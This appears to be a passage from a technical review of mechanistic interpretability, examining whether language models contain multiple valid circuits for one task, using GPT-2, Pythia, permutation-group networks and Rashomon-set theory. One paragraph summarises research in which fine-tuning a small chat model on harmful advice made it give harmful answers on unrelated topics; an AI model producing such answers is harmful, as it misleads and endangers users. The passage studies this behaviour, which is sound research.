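In other experiments, networks trained on several gates at once had fewer readings per gate, at least up to four gates. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so single-task networks may exaggerate the problem of multiple valid circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), a follow-up on similar networks, confirms that wider hidden layers contain more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

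Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have three neurons each before the single output, contain 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to all of the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. But these circuits all include every neuron in the large early layers, so they do not show that the network has several sparse circuits.

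### Two circuits for one task

The main evidence from language models comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, in which Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ as much as possible. They start with an ordinary DiscoGP run, which learns a mask by gradient descent. Let $R$ be the set of edges it selects. The next run has an extra term in its loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

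where $E$ is the set of all edges, $l_e$ is the number that the mask learns for edge $e$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Each edge from $R$ that the new mask turns on raises the loss, so the search uses other edges where it can.

The two best-known circuits from this search both perform the indirect-object task perfectly but share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, involving grammatical agreement and Python documentation, pairs of circuits had accuracies of 91% to 100% and overlaps of 5% to 11%.

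The 4.1% overlap is an extreme case. In a separate series of 20 runs with the penalty, the first two circuits overlapped by 12.9%. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, and both were again perfect. The penalty therefore increases the disagreement, but most of the disagreement occurs even without it.

The two best-known circuits share 64% of their components, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they differ mainly in their wiring. But the circuits contain 68% and 73% of all components, so random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. Circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that, in the Gemma-2 models it covers, EAP-IG's component-level circuits for any two tasks overlap by at least 62%.

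### Twenty runs and a common core

Chen and colleagues then compared all 20 circuits in the series. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. When they varied only the random seed, 20 edges appeared in every circuit and 6,560 in at least one. They take this as evidence that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 runs is a strict test. If a core of 1,000 edges existed and each run found each of those edges with a probability of 80%, only about 12 would appear in every run. The union of the runs is more informative. It would contain about 1,000 edges if the runs drew only from such a core, and about 14,300 if the circuits were independent random sets of the observed sizes. The actual union of 7,382 edges lies between the two.

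The 11 shared edges give a stronger reason to doubt the conclusion. With everything else set to zero, the model still chooses the right name more than 90% of the time. All 20 circuits therefore contain the same small circuit, which is enough to do most of the task, plus about 900 other edges. Jaccard overlap weights all these edges equally, so it hides what the circuits have in common.

Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three edges from the 11, with an accuracy of 86.7%. Deleting those three edges from the larger circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, which is close to guessing. When the researchers barred the three edges from the start, DiscoGP found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. So there does seem to be a core for this task and method.

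Chen and colleagues reply that the core is needed only because the dataset mixes two orders of names. When they searched each order separately, they found sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges. But separating the orders makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in one order and always the second in the other. A circuit can then succeed by copying the name from a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so the circuits they found may be alternatives for a simpler task.

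### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many different circuits. Suppose that each edge $e$ adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{s}_e$ to the model's outputs on a list of prompts, so that a circuit $C$ contributes

$$\mathbf{S}(C)=\sum_{e\in C}\mathbf{s}_e.$$

Let the vectors have $D$ entries, none larger than $B$ in size. For a circuit of $s$ edges, every entry of $\mathbf{S}(C)$ then lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Dividing this range into steps of width $\delta$ produces a grid with at most

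$$K=\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\Big\rceil+1\Big)^{D}$$

cells. There are $\binom{|E|}{s}$ circuits of this size. If that number exceeds $K$, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, and their contributions differ by no more than $\delta$ in any entry. If the gap between the model's top two logits is large enough, such a small difference cannot change the prediction.

Two circuits in one cell could still be near copies of each other. Let $V_\tau$ be the number of circuits whose overlap with a given circuit exceeds $\tau$. Some cell must contain two circuits with an overlap of $\tau$ or less if

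$$\frac{1}{K}\binom{|E|}{s}>1+V_\tau.$$

The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the effects of edges are additive and that the normalization steps between layers can be ignored. Additivity is a reasonable approximation for small changes to a model, but isolating these circuits switches off about 96% of the edges.

The proof also has a gap. Two circuits in the same cell behave like each other, but they are faithful only if they are also close to the full model. The proof assumes this closeness without deriving it from the counting.

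The counting condition is also hard to satisfy. For circuits of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, the condition for an overlap of 4.1% or less holds only for lists of up to four prompts when we record only one logit difference per prompt and set $\delta$ to the largest effect that any single edge can have. This calculation counts all 32,491 edges, whereas the proof counts only heads and MLPs, of which GPT-2 small has 156. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, suitable pairs may exist for much longer lists, though the theorem does not guarantee them.

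### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers knew long before these experiments that this task involves redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like the main copying heads even before the ablation, while the others attended to the names in different ways. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate for damage because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

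*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined how this repair works. When the main copying heads predict a name, backup heads attend less to it. Ablating the copying heads removes this effect, so the backup heads attend to the name and copy it. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, normally suppress the prediction. Without the copying heads, they have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the repair.

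McGrath and colleagues (2023) named a similar phenomenon the hydra effect. After an experimenter ablates an important head or layer, a later component compensates for the loss.

In both cases, one mechanism produces the behavior in the intact model and another takes over after damage. A researcher can describe this unambiguously by listing the main heads and their backups. By contrast, Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active during normal operation, so none of them is the main mechanism or a backup.

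Their experiments do not establish this. To test a circuit, they set every other edge to zero, which is far more drastic than disabling three heads. If ablating three heads activates the backups, ablating 96% of the edges could activate them too. A circuit that works under these conditions might depend on components that contribute little when the model is intact.

### Whether the model uses the circuits a mask finds

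A learned mask might also produce a mechanism that the model never uses, not even as a backup. The mask has 32,491 switches, and training sets them so that one of two names gets the higher score. Although the weights come from the model, this search determines which combination of edges is active.

Chen and colleagues do run one test in which they remove a circuit's edges and leave all the others on. Removing the 1,158 edges of the first well-known circuit reduces accuracy to 46.2%, so at least some of those edges matter in the full model. The model fails even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges are still in place, whereas in an OR gate the second circuit would have kept it working.

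The second circuit may depend on some of the 96 edges that the two circuits share, or the other 30,000 active edges may interfere with it. In either case, it does not work as an independent mechanism inside the full model. DiscoGP's loss also rewards masks for choosing edges whose removal makes the rest of the model fail, so the low score is partly a result of what the search optimized.

Training the same masks on a copy of GPT-2 with shuffled weights would show how much accuracy the search can produce by itself, but Chen and colleagues do not report this control. The network experiments by Méloux and colleagues offer a limited comparison. Some of their networks with random, untrained weights happened to compute a logic gate, and these also had several perfect explanations. Finding several explanations is therefore not evidence that training created several mechanisms.

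### How three edges could solve the task

The three-edge circuit is small enough to analyze by hand. Its edges form a single chain:

1. The input embedding feeds the first MLP.
2. The first MLP feeds the value input of head 10.7.
3. Head 10.7 feeds the final output.

Head 10.7 is an odd choice for this job. Wang and colleagues classed it as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to. McDougall and colleagues found that it does this for words in general, attending to a word the model is about to repeat and making that word less likely. In the Mary and John example, it therefore attends to "Mary", the correct answer, and makes it less likely.

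The explanation that follows is an inference from the published descriptions of the head and the circuit, and neither paper tests it. With only three edges active, the head's query and key inputs are zero at every token position. All positions then get the same attention score, so the head divides its attention evenly over the prompt. If the prompt has $n$ tokens and $v(t)$ is what the head writes when it attends fully to token $t$, its output at the last position is

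$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v(t_j),$$

apart from a constant.

Each occurrence of a name adds to the suppression of that name. Let $c_{\text{Mary}}$ and $c_{\text{John}}$ be the amounts by which full attention to each name lowers its own logit. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so if the effects of other tokens are ignored, the logit difference in favor of "Mary" is proportional to

$$2c_{\text{John}}-c_{\text{Mary}}.$$

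This is positive unless the head suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John". The circuit can therefore find the answer by counting how often each name appears and suppressing the more frequent one.

The published measurements support the main step. McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's effect along the path that the three edges form, from the first MLP through the head's values to the output. For 84.7% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. Differences in how strongly the head suppresses each name, along with the effects of other words, could explain why the circuit reaches 86.7% rather than 100%.

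If this is right, the circuit does not show how GPT-2 solves the task. In the intact model, the head's attention depends on what earlier heads predict, and its suppression makes the right name less likely. Zero ablation removes the signals that direct its attention, and the same suppression then makes the right name more likely.

Two experiments could test whether the three-edge circuit just counts names. Shuffling the words of each prompt should hardly affect it, because counting does not depend on word order. It should also do little better than chance when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested the full model on such prompts, adding a sentence in the middle that mentions the recipient again. The model still preferred the right name 77% of the time, so it relies on more than a count.

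The larger circuits could work differently, because they may include edges that direct the head's attention. Their performance collapses without the three edges, but this does not prove that they count names, because one of the three connects the input to the first MLP, which many other components depend on.

### Removing the three edges from the full model

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. They removed the edges from the full model in every combination:

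| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They describe this as evidence about the three-edge circuit itself, but they made the removals in the full model. In the circuit on its own, the three edges are the only route from the prompt to the output, so removing any one of them prevents the output from depending on the names.

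The results are also strange for edges on the same path. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so the first removal should do all the damage the path can account for and the second should add none, but the table shows the reverse.

Each edge also belongs to other paths, but the pair around head 10.7 is still hard to explain. Once the head's output edge is removed, the edge into its values can matter only through the few later components the head feeds. Removing the value edge then lowers performance by 68 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points when the output edge is intact. To explain the difference, the head's direct output would have to preserve the right answer, but Wang and colleagues found that this output works against the right answer.

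An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. A model that had only lost the relevant information would not choose the wrong name so often. All four combinations of two or three edges score within half a point of one another, which suggests a common cause, possibly in the evaluation itself. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so others can check this.

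### Other methods and stricter criteria

Some of the evidence for multiple circuits does not depend on zero ablation. The table compares results for indirect object identification from Chen and colleagues' ACDC runs with different head orders, Edge Pruning runs with different random seeds, and Chen and colleagues' DiscoGP runs.

| Method | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Average circuit | Average accuracy |
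|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 226 | 787 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.7% |
| DiscoGP, seeds only | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP, reuse penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.6% |

The intersection shrinks with every added run, so the rows are strictly comparable only if they use the same number of runs, and Chen and colleagues report that number only for DiscoGP, which had 20 runs. Still, the choice of ablation seems to matter a great deal, since about half of an average ACDC circuit appears in every run under interchange ablation, compared with 14% under zero ablation.

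EAP's results provide less evidence that several good circuits exist. In the runs that differed only in the names, EAP's circuits overlapped less as Chen and colleagues kept more edges. But these circuits performed poorly on the task, so the falling overlap mainly shows that EAP's selections are unstable.

The two versions of Edge Pruning differ only in their loss. The original loss, KL divergence, covers every possible next token, while the task loss is based only on predicting the right name. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.34 with KL divergence and by 0.064 with the task loss. The same change lowered the minimum overlap on Python documentation from 0.344 to 0.109.

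Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL loss only makes the method look stable, because it retains edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. That may be part of the reason. But choosing between two names is a very weak requirement, and the counting explanation shows how a circuit could meet it without resembling the model's own computation. Matching the whole distribution rules out many such shortcuts. It still leaves circuits that differ in more than half of their combined edges, so a stricter criterion leaves fewer acceptable circuits, but more than one.

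## Whether different circuits compute the same thing

Two circuits are functionally equivalent if they compute the same thing, and testing for this takes more than Jaccard overlap and average accuracy. Jaccard overlap compares only the circuits' structure, and circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same computation. Average accuracy measures only how often each circuit gives the right answer, so circuits with equal accuracy may carry out different computations.

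### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence. The other two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each design, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not be used to tell which models sorted and which counted.

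An average score also doesn't show which prompts a circuit gets wrong. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts may fail on the same prompts, or on entirely different ones, in which case they agree on only 80%. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that the published circuits for indirect objects and Python documentation can differ greatly from the full model on individual prompts, despite good average scores. For example, the indirect-object circuit did badly on sentences about romance.

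Three other tests are more demanding:

- **Transfer:** run a circuit on prompts from the condition in which another circuit was found.
- **Interchange:** copy an internal state from a run in one condition into a run in another, and check whether the output follows the copied state.
- **Prompt-by-prompt comparison:** check whether two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts.

Researchers can also swap internal signals between models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small chat model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. Each copy then gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. Three attention heads ranked among the five most important in all three copies. Replacing those heads' signals with the original model's weakened a copy's preference for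 harmful answers, and using another copy's signals instead restored 59% to 119% of the lost preference on average. The heads have similar effects in the three copies, at least on the nine prompts tested, but the swap does not show that they compute their signals in the same way.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied all three tests in their Pythia study, which produced 75 ACDC circuits for the copying task. The task follows the same rule in all five conditions: the four frequency bands, from rarer to more common words, and the mixture.

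The circuits differed in structure, but mostly for reasons unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in every model. Drawing new words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band.

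To test transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a universal core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added further edges from one condition's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}.$$

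A ratio of 1 means the added edges help equally everywhere, and a ratio near 0 means they help only where ACDC found them.

| Pythia model | Core's share of circuit accuracy | Gain, own condition | Gain, other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 71% | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| 160M | 67% | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410M | 53% | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1B | 45% | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
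| 1.4B | 14% | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges produced a gain of at most 0.03. Efficiency is highest in the largest model, mainly because its core is weak and its gains are large. The two gains differ by about 0.02 in every model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues say the added edges are those that appear in only one condition's circuit, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. The gains in the third column match, to two digits, the entire gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. Yet the researchers also report that edges from only one condition close almost none of that gap. The test probably added every edge in the circuit outside the core. If so, it shows that whole circuits transfer well, but not that the edges unique to one condition are useful in the others.

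A looser core, made up of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions, gives clearer evidence of shared structure. It recovers at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in the four models above 70M parameters. Circuits from the same band also work on one another's prompts. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appear in all three of its circuits, yet each circuit is practically as accurate on prompts from another draw as on prompts from its own.

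Transfer between common and rare words is less complete. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands are 92% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands are only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. The smaller circuits may be incomplete versions of the same mechanism, but the model could also use extra components for rare words.

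### Answers and internal states

In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts about whether the answer was right or wrong. This sounds like strong agreement, but accurate circuits often agree by chance. If two circuits have accuracy $p$ and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies on their own conditions, 88% to 96%, would give an agreement of 79% to 92%. The observed rates are therefore about what unrelated errors would produce. The comparison between pairs is more useful. Circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band, so there is no sign that each band has its own pattern of errors.

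In the interchange test, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the full model's residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

These figures are for the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. At that layer, the state at the last token practically determines the output, so the swap transfers an answer the model has already computed and shows little about how the model reached it. The results for the two largest models are more informative because their best layers come earlier, though still late in the network (the fourteenth of 16 and the twenty-second of 24).

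### What the tests can detect

To check that their tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a task that requires two mechanisms. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of the ten small transformers they trained learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not table lookup, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

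The tests detected the two mechanisms in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of −0.06. Their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. This is good evidence that the method can find a clean split between mechanisms, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish mechanisms that share many components, which may be more common in pretrained models.

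The copying study could also miss small effects. The smallest accuracy advantage for a circuit's own band that it had an 80% chance of detecting was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model. It found a statistically significant advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because the advantage disappears under zero ablation and is not significant under mean ablation.

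That explanation is not well supported. Zero ablation reduces the three largest models to near-zero accuracy, which leaves no advantage to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is 0.05 to 0.07, which is larger than under resampling but not significant because the measurements are noisier. A small difference between bands may be real. Because the circuits ignore token positions, the tests could also miss cases where bands use the same edge at different positions.

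A smaller replication used subject-verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Across three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99, and only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage (0.019) for a circuit's own band. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. The pattern in the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the interchange test on this task.

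Circuits can transfer much less well when prompts differ in something other than word frequency. When Rai and colleagues compared variants of several tasks, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, which involve the same kind of copying, but for only 28 of 101 pairs in an entity-binding task with objects in boxes. Copying may be an unusually uniform task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

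### Keeping edges or keeping components

The results also depend on what an experimenter leaves active when running a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the discovery method selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes one of a head's hundred outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps all hundred.

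Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the universal core with both evaluation methods. Source-level evaluation raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from 12% to about 97%. The core contains too few edges to do the task, but its components have enough other connections to make up for the missing ones. The 85-point gain is an extreme case because this core is so incomplete. The full circuits in the same model are already 88% accurate, so they could gain at most 12 points.

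Source-level evaluation also cannot distinguish between circuits that connect the same components through different edges. It runs the same set of connections for both circuits, so they always get the same score, whether or not the edges that differ between them matter.

### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers can also agree on which parts of a network run an algorithm but disagree about what the algorithm is. The best-documented case involves small networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, and together they form a group called $S_5$. Each network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and must output $ab$, the result of applying $b$ and then $a$. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero.

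Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. In their account, the network works in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies these to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

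The trace is largest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. With ordinary permutation matrices, for example, the trace is the number of items that stay in place, and only the identity keeps all five in place.

In the paper's main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. One represents each permutation as a four-by-four matrix, and the other records only whether the permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. Removing the hidden layer's $\rho(ab)$ signal for the four-by-four representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

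*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and architecture but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the even-odd signal. Its explanation uses cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property, such as sending item 1 to place 5.

The product $ab$ sends 1 to 5 exactly when $b$ sends 1 to some place $k$ and $a$ sends $k$ to 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one that depends only on where $b$ sends 1 and one that depends only on which place $a$ sends to 5. The numbers cancel if the places match, so whenever the neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that sends 1 to 5. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative, so other neurons with the signs reversed detect those mismatches. Checks for all 25 combinations of start and end identify the permutation.

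Stander and colleagues tested this in 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron respond to sums of either sign, lowered the loss. They also argued that the two accounts cannot be equivalent, because $S_5$ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but far fewer basic representations.

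### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each team had identified a real property of the neurons. For the four-by-four representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues call such a collection a $\rho$-set. The input that a neuron receives from a permutation $g$ has the form

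$$f(g)=\mathbf{a}^{\top}\rho(g)\,\mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is one of the five vectors and $\mathbf{a}$ is a fixed direction. This is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(g)$, which is the property that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. And because $\rho(g)\mathbf{b}$ is always one of the same five vectors, $f$ takes at most five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues had noticed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

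Their account also explains how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account did fully. The network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, so five vectors require 25 neurons. This explains why networks in the first study often learned one four-by-four representation but rarely another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

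The researchers tested each explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network without running it on every pair of permutations. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the right answer's margin over the other answers in the idealized network, and how far the real network's outputs could differ. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right.

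Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The $\rho$-set explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, with results close to 100% or 0% for most networks. Inspection showed that the weights of 45 networks did not fit the $\rho$-set explanation. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

An explanation with a guarantee of 0% can still be correct, because the program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open. But the earlier interventions were weak evidence too, since an intervention supports one explanation over another only if they predict different results. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit, the results went in the same direction as before.

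*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites this dispute as a reason for better auditing, but it goes too far in saying that differences in method made the two accounts incomparable. Both teams studied the same task and architecture, and the third paper compared their claims mathematically. Later work has built on that result. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two accounts as unified, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea of cosets to networks that do modular addition.

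### One mechanism described twice

Sun and Toneva define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The matrix and coset accounts are not equivalent by this definition, because a neuron can have either account's property without the other's. Both partially describe the same mechanism, at least in the networks that the $\rho$-set account explains.

Sun and Toneva also propose a practical test that does not require knowing either network's algorithm. The test creates variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, then checks whether the network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. A score of 0 means its own variants are always closer, and 1 means they show no tendency to be closer. For the hand-built models, the average score between sorting and counting designs was 0.01.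 On indirect object identification, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. But the test relies on a circuit to identify which parts can be safely changed, so a wrong circuit could distort the result.

Two circuits in the same model must transfer in both directions to count as computing the same thing, but this is not sufficient, because two independent routes, like the edges of the OR gate, would also pass. Removing one circuit from the full model would reveal a second route. In the Pythia models, removing any one of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%, so none of them has a complete backup. The circuits could still contain alternative branches around a shared core. Researchers would need to remove the branches separately and together to find out.

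The case for a single mechanism would be strongest if the two circuits also made the same errors more often than expected from their accuracies, and if their internal states were interchangeable well before the answer forms. If both circuits followed from a common description, as the permutation networks do, that description would explain why they look different.

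## Rashomon sets and underspecification applied to circuits

Breiman (2001) named the problem of equally good explanations in statistics the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories. The theory that followed concerns different models fitted to the same data. With some changes, it can also describe all the acceptable circuits in one model, not just the one a particular search returns.

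### Many equally good models

Breiman's simplest example is a regression that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of variables. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best formula using only five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting formulas have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three formulas that would lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Together they use 14 variables, only one of which appears in more than one formula.

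Other kinds of model behave the same way. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Removing a random 2% to 3% of the data could produce a very different decision tree with almost the same error. He links this to instability, because when many models are nearly tied, a slight change in the data can change which one is fitted. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that such ties prevent a statistician from determining which model generated the data.

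Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed studying the whole set of good models. They choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and define the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}L(f)\le\mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\},$$

where $\mathbb{E}L$ is the expected loss. To measure how much a model relies on a variable, they scramble that variable's values across the dataset and divide the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles.

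They then report the lowest and highest reliance in the set. If the highest is low, no good model relies much on the variable, and a statistician can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest is high, every good model depends on it. The range describes the prediction problem and the class of models, so it does not depend on which algorithm fits them. Fisher and colleagues used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

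Models that rely on different variables may still make the same predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of how often competing models make different predictions. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline.

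Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ greatly. In one of their examples, four classifiers each get a different quarter of 100 cases wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%, but at least two classifiers disagree on each case, so the ambiguity is 100%. In a real dataset on reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. The choice among such models affected the predictions for 44%.

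The same distinction applies to circuits, and comparing them only in pairs can hide how often the full set disagrees. If 20 circuits each fail to match the model on a separate 5% of prompts, any two of them disagree on only 10% of prompts, but every prompt has one circuit that fails.

### Core, reach and importance

To apply the idea to one fixed model, let $E$ be its set of edges and fix the specification, including the prompts, ablation and metric. Let $U(C)$ be the unfaithfulness of a circuit $C$, the gap between its behavior and the full model's. The set of acceptable circuits is

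$$\mathcal{R}(k,\varepsilon)=\{C\subseteq E:\ |C|\le k,\ U(C)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The full model serves as $f_{\text{ref}}$ and has an unfaithfulness of zero. Without the size limit $k$, the full model would qualify as a perfect but useless explanation of itself. If $k$ is too small, the set is empty.

When it is not empty, three quantities summarize it. The core contains the edges that appear in every member, and the reach contains those that appear in at least one:

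$$\text{core}=\bigcap_{C\in\mathcal{R}}C,\qquad \text{reach}=\bigcup_{C\in\mathcal{R}}C.$$

The third is each edge's range of importance. The importance of edge $e$ in circuit $C$ is

$$I_e(C)=U(C\setminus\{e\})-U(C),$$

or zero if $C$ does not contain $e$. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the members. This definition uses a difference because a perfect circuit has an unfaithfulness of zero, which would make a ratio undefined.

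For the OR gate, let $U$ be 1 minus the output on the clean prompt. With $\varepsilon=0$, the results are:

| Size limit | Acceptable circuits | Core | Reach | Importance of each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ | empty | $a$, $b$ | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{a,b\}$ | empty | $a$, $b$ | 0 to 1 |

The core is empty even though the behavior depends entirely on these two edges. Each edge's importance ranges from 0 to 1 because the edge is essential in one acceptable circuit and unnecessary in another. In an AND gate, which needs both signals, the only acceptable circuit is $\{a,b\}$, so both edges belong to the core and each has an importance of exactly 1.

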